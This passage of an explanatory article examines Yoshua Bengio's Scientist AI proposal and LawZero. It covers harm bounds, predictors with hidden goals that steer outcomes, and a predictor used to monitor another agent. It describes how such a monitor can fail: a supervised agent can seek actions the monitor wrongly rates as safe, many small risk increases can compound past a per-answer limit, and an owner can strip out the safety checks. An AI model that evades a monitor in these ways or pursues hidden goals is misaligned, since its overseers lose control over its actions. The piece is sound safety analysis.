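If R is one in a billion and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million. A predictor is "dangerous" if it would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit, even when the scaffold withholds answers it rates as too risky.

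They argue that R is tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and a disaster requires it to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000.

They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent. But they could easily share a cause. A predictor that doesn't recognise slow manipulation could make all 10,000 errors because of that one flaw, and such a flaw may not be rare. The theorem would still be true, but R would be much larger. Bengio and his coauthors acknowledge that R and C can't be calculated directly in practice.

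For C, they rely mainly on the rule that training must not favour a predictor because of its effects. In their formal version, if two futures are equally likely given the past and their labels are swapped everywhere, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled copy alike, so it can't reward a preference for either future. In one example, a counter moves left or right at random, and forecasts can shift the odds. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the counter to +5 from both sides, but it could still steer it to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is.

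A predictor might also have knowledge that never appears in its answers. Requiring the Explainer to state its reasons in words helps, because reasons that don't support the conclusion will produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. Bengio and his coauthors accept that this only partly solves the problem, since a network may contain knowledge it can't express as statements.

### Experiments and decision loops

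The 2025 paper replies that when records can't distinguish between two causal theories, a predictor can design an experiment without carrying it out. In the clinic with the hidden severity, suppose the drug seems equally likely to be useful or useless. If a coin flip assigns the drug to the next patient, the chance of recovery is 80% with a useful drug and 60% with a useless one, so the result gives about 0.035 bits of information, on average, about which kind of drug it is. A predictor can calculate this expected information for thousands of possible experiments and recommend the best.

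People would still have to run the experiment, and the most informative one may be dangerous. For example, testing a suspected poison on healthy volunteers would quickly show whether it is toxic. The choice of experiment therefore needs its own check for harm. If a laboratory automatically carried out every recommendation, the predictor and the laboratory would together be acting on the world.

The same is true of any goal. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that someone could ask the system how to achieve something, take the recommended action, report what happened, and ask again. A short program could do this continuously. The owner of the company with electronic companions could ask which message to each customer would bring in the most money. The paper recommends security measures, legal limits and checks by the Scientist AI itself, but an owner who controls the whole system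 could remove those checks.

Using the predictor to check another agent also puts it in a decision loop, though in a narrower role. The 2026 design compares the odds of harm if the scaffold releases an answer with the odds if it doesn't, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds too much. This assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't true in an emergency such as a house fire. Small increases can also compound. If each of 500 answers raises the odds of a disaster by 1%, together they multiply the odds by about 145, turning a chance of 1 in 1,000 into about 1 in 8. Bengio and his coauthors say a real system would need a limit on total risk, but they leave its design to later work.

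The supervised agent may also look for actions that the predictor wrongly considers safe, which the 2024 paper lists as an open problem. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio thinks the checking system must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A Scientist AI would then have to remain at least as smart as the leading companies' agents, even if it never became an agent itself.

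### What LawZero has built so far

On 3 June 2025, Bengio announced LawZero, a nonprofit for developing Scientist AI, as TIME reported in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. TRT World reported that its initial funding was $30 million. The plan was to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

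By January 2026, Bengio was more optimistic. He said he was convinced that people could build AI systems without hidden goals, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), which drew on his interview with *Fortune*. He also warned that people could misuse even a safe method.

LawZero's formal case, published in July 2026, reports no working Scientist AI and no measured results from one. The paper sets requirements for the program that sorts claims from facts but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. The accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes experiments that would test the paper's assumptions. It also says LawZero is now researching agents built on the predictor, which the paper's safety argument doesn't cover.

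The slot-machine experiment tested only the harm bound, with all the theories listed in advance. A real Scientist AI would have to generate its own theories from text and approximate their probabilities with a neural network. The 2026 design calls for training this network from scratch, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that adapting an existing language model could provide early evidence. Researchers could check whether the adapted model gives different answers to "is this true?" and "would people say this?" They could also train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare, but the search could not prove that claim.
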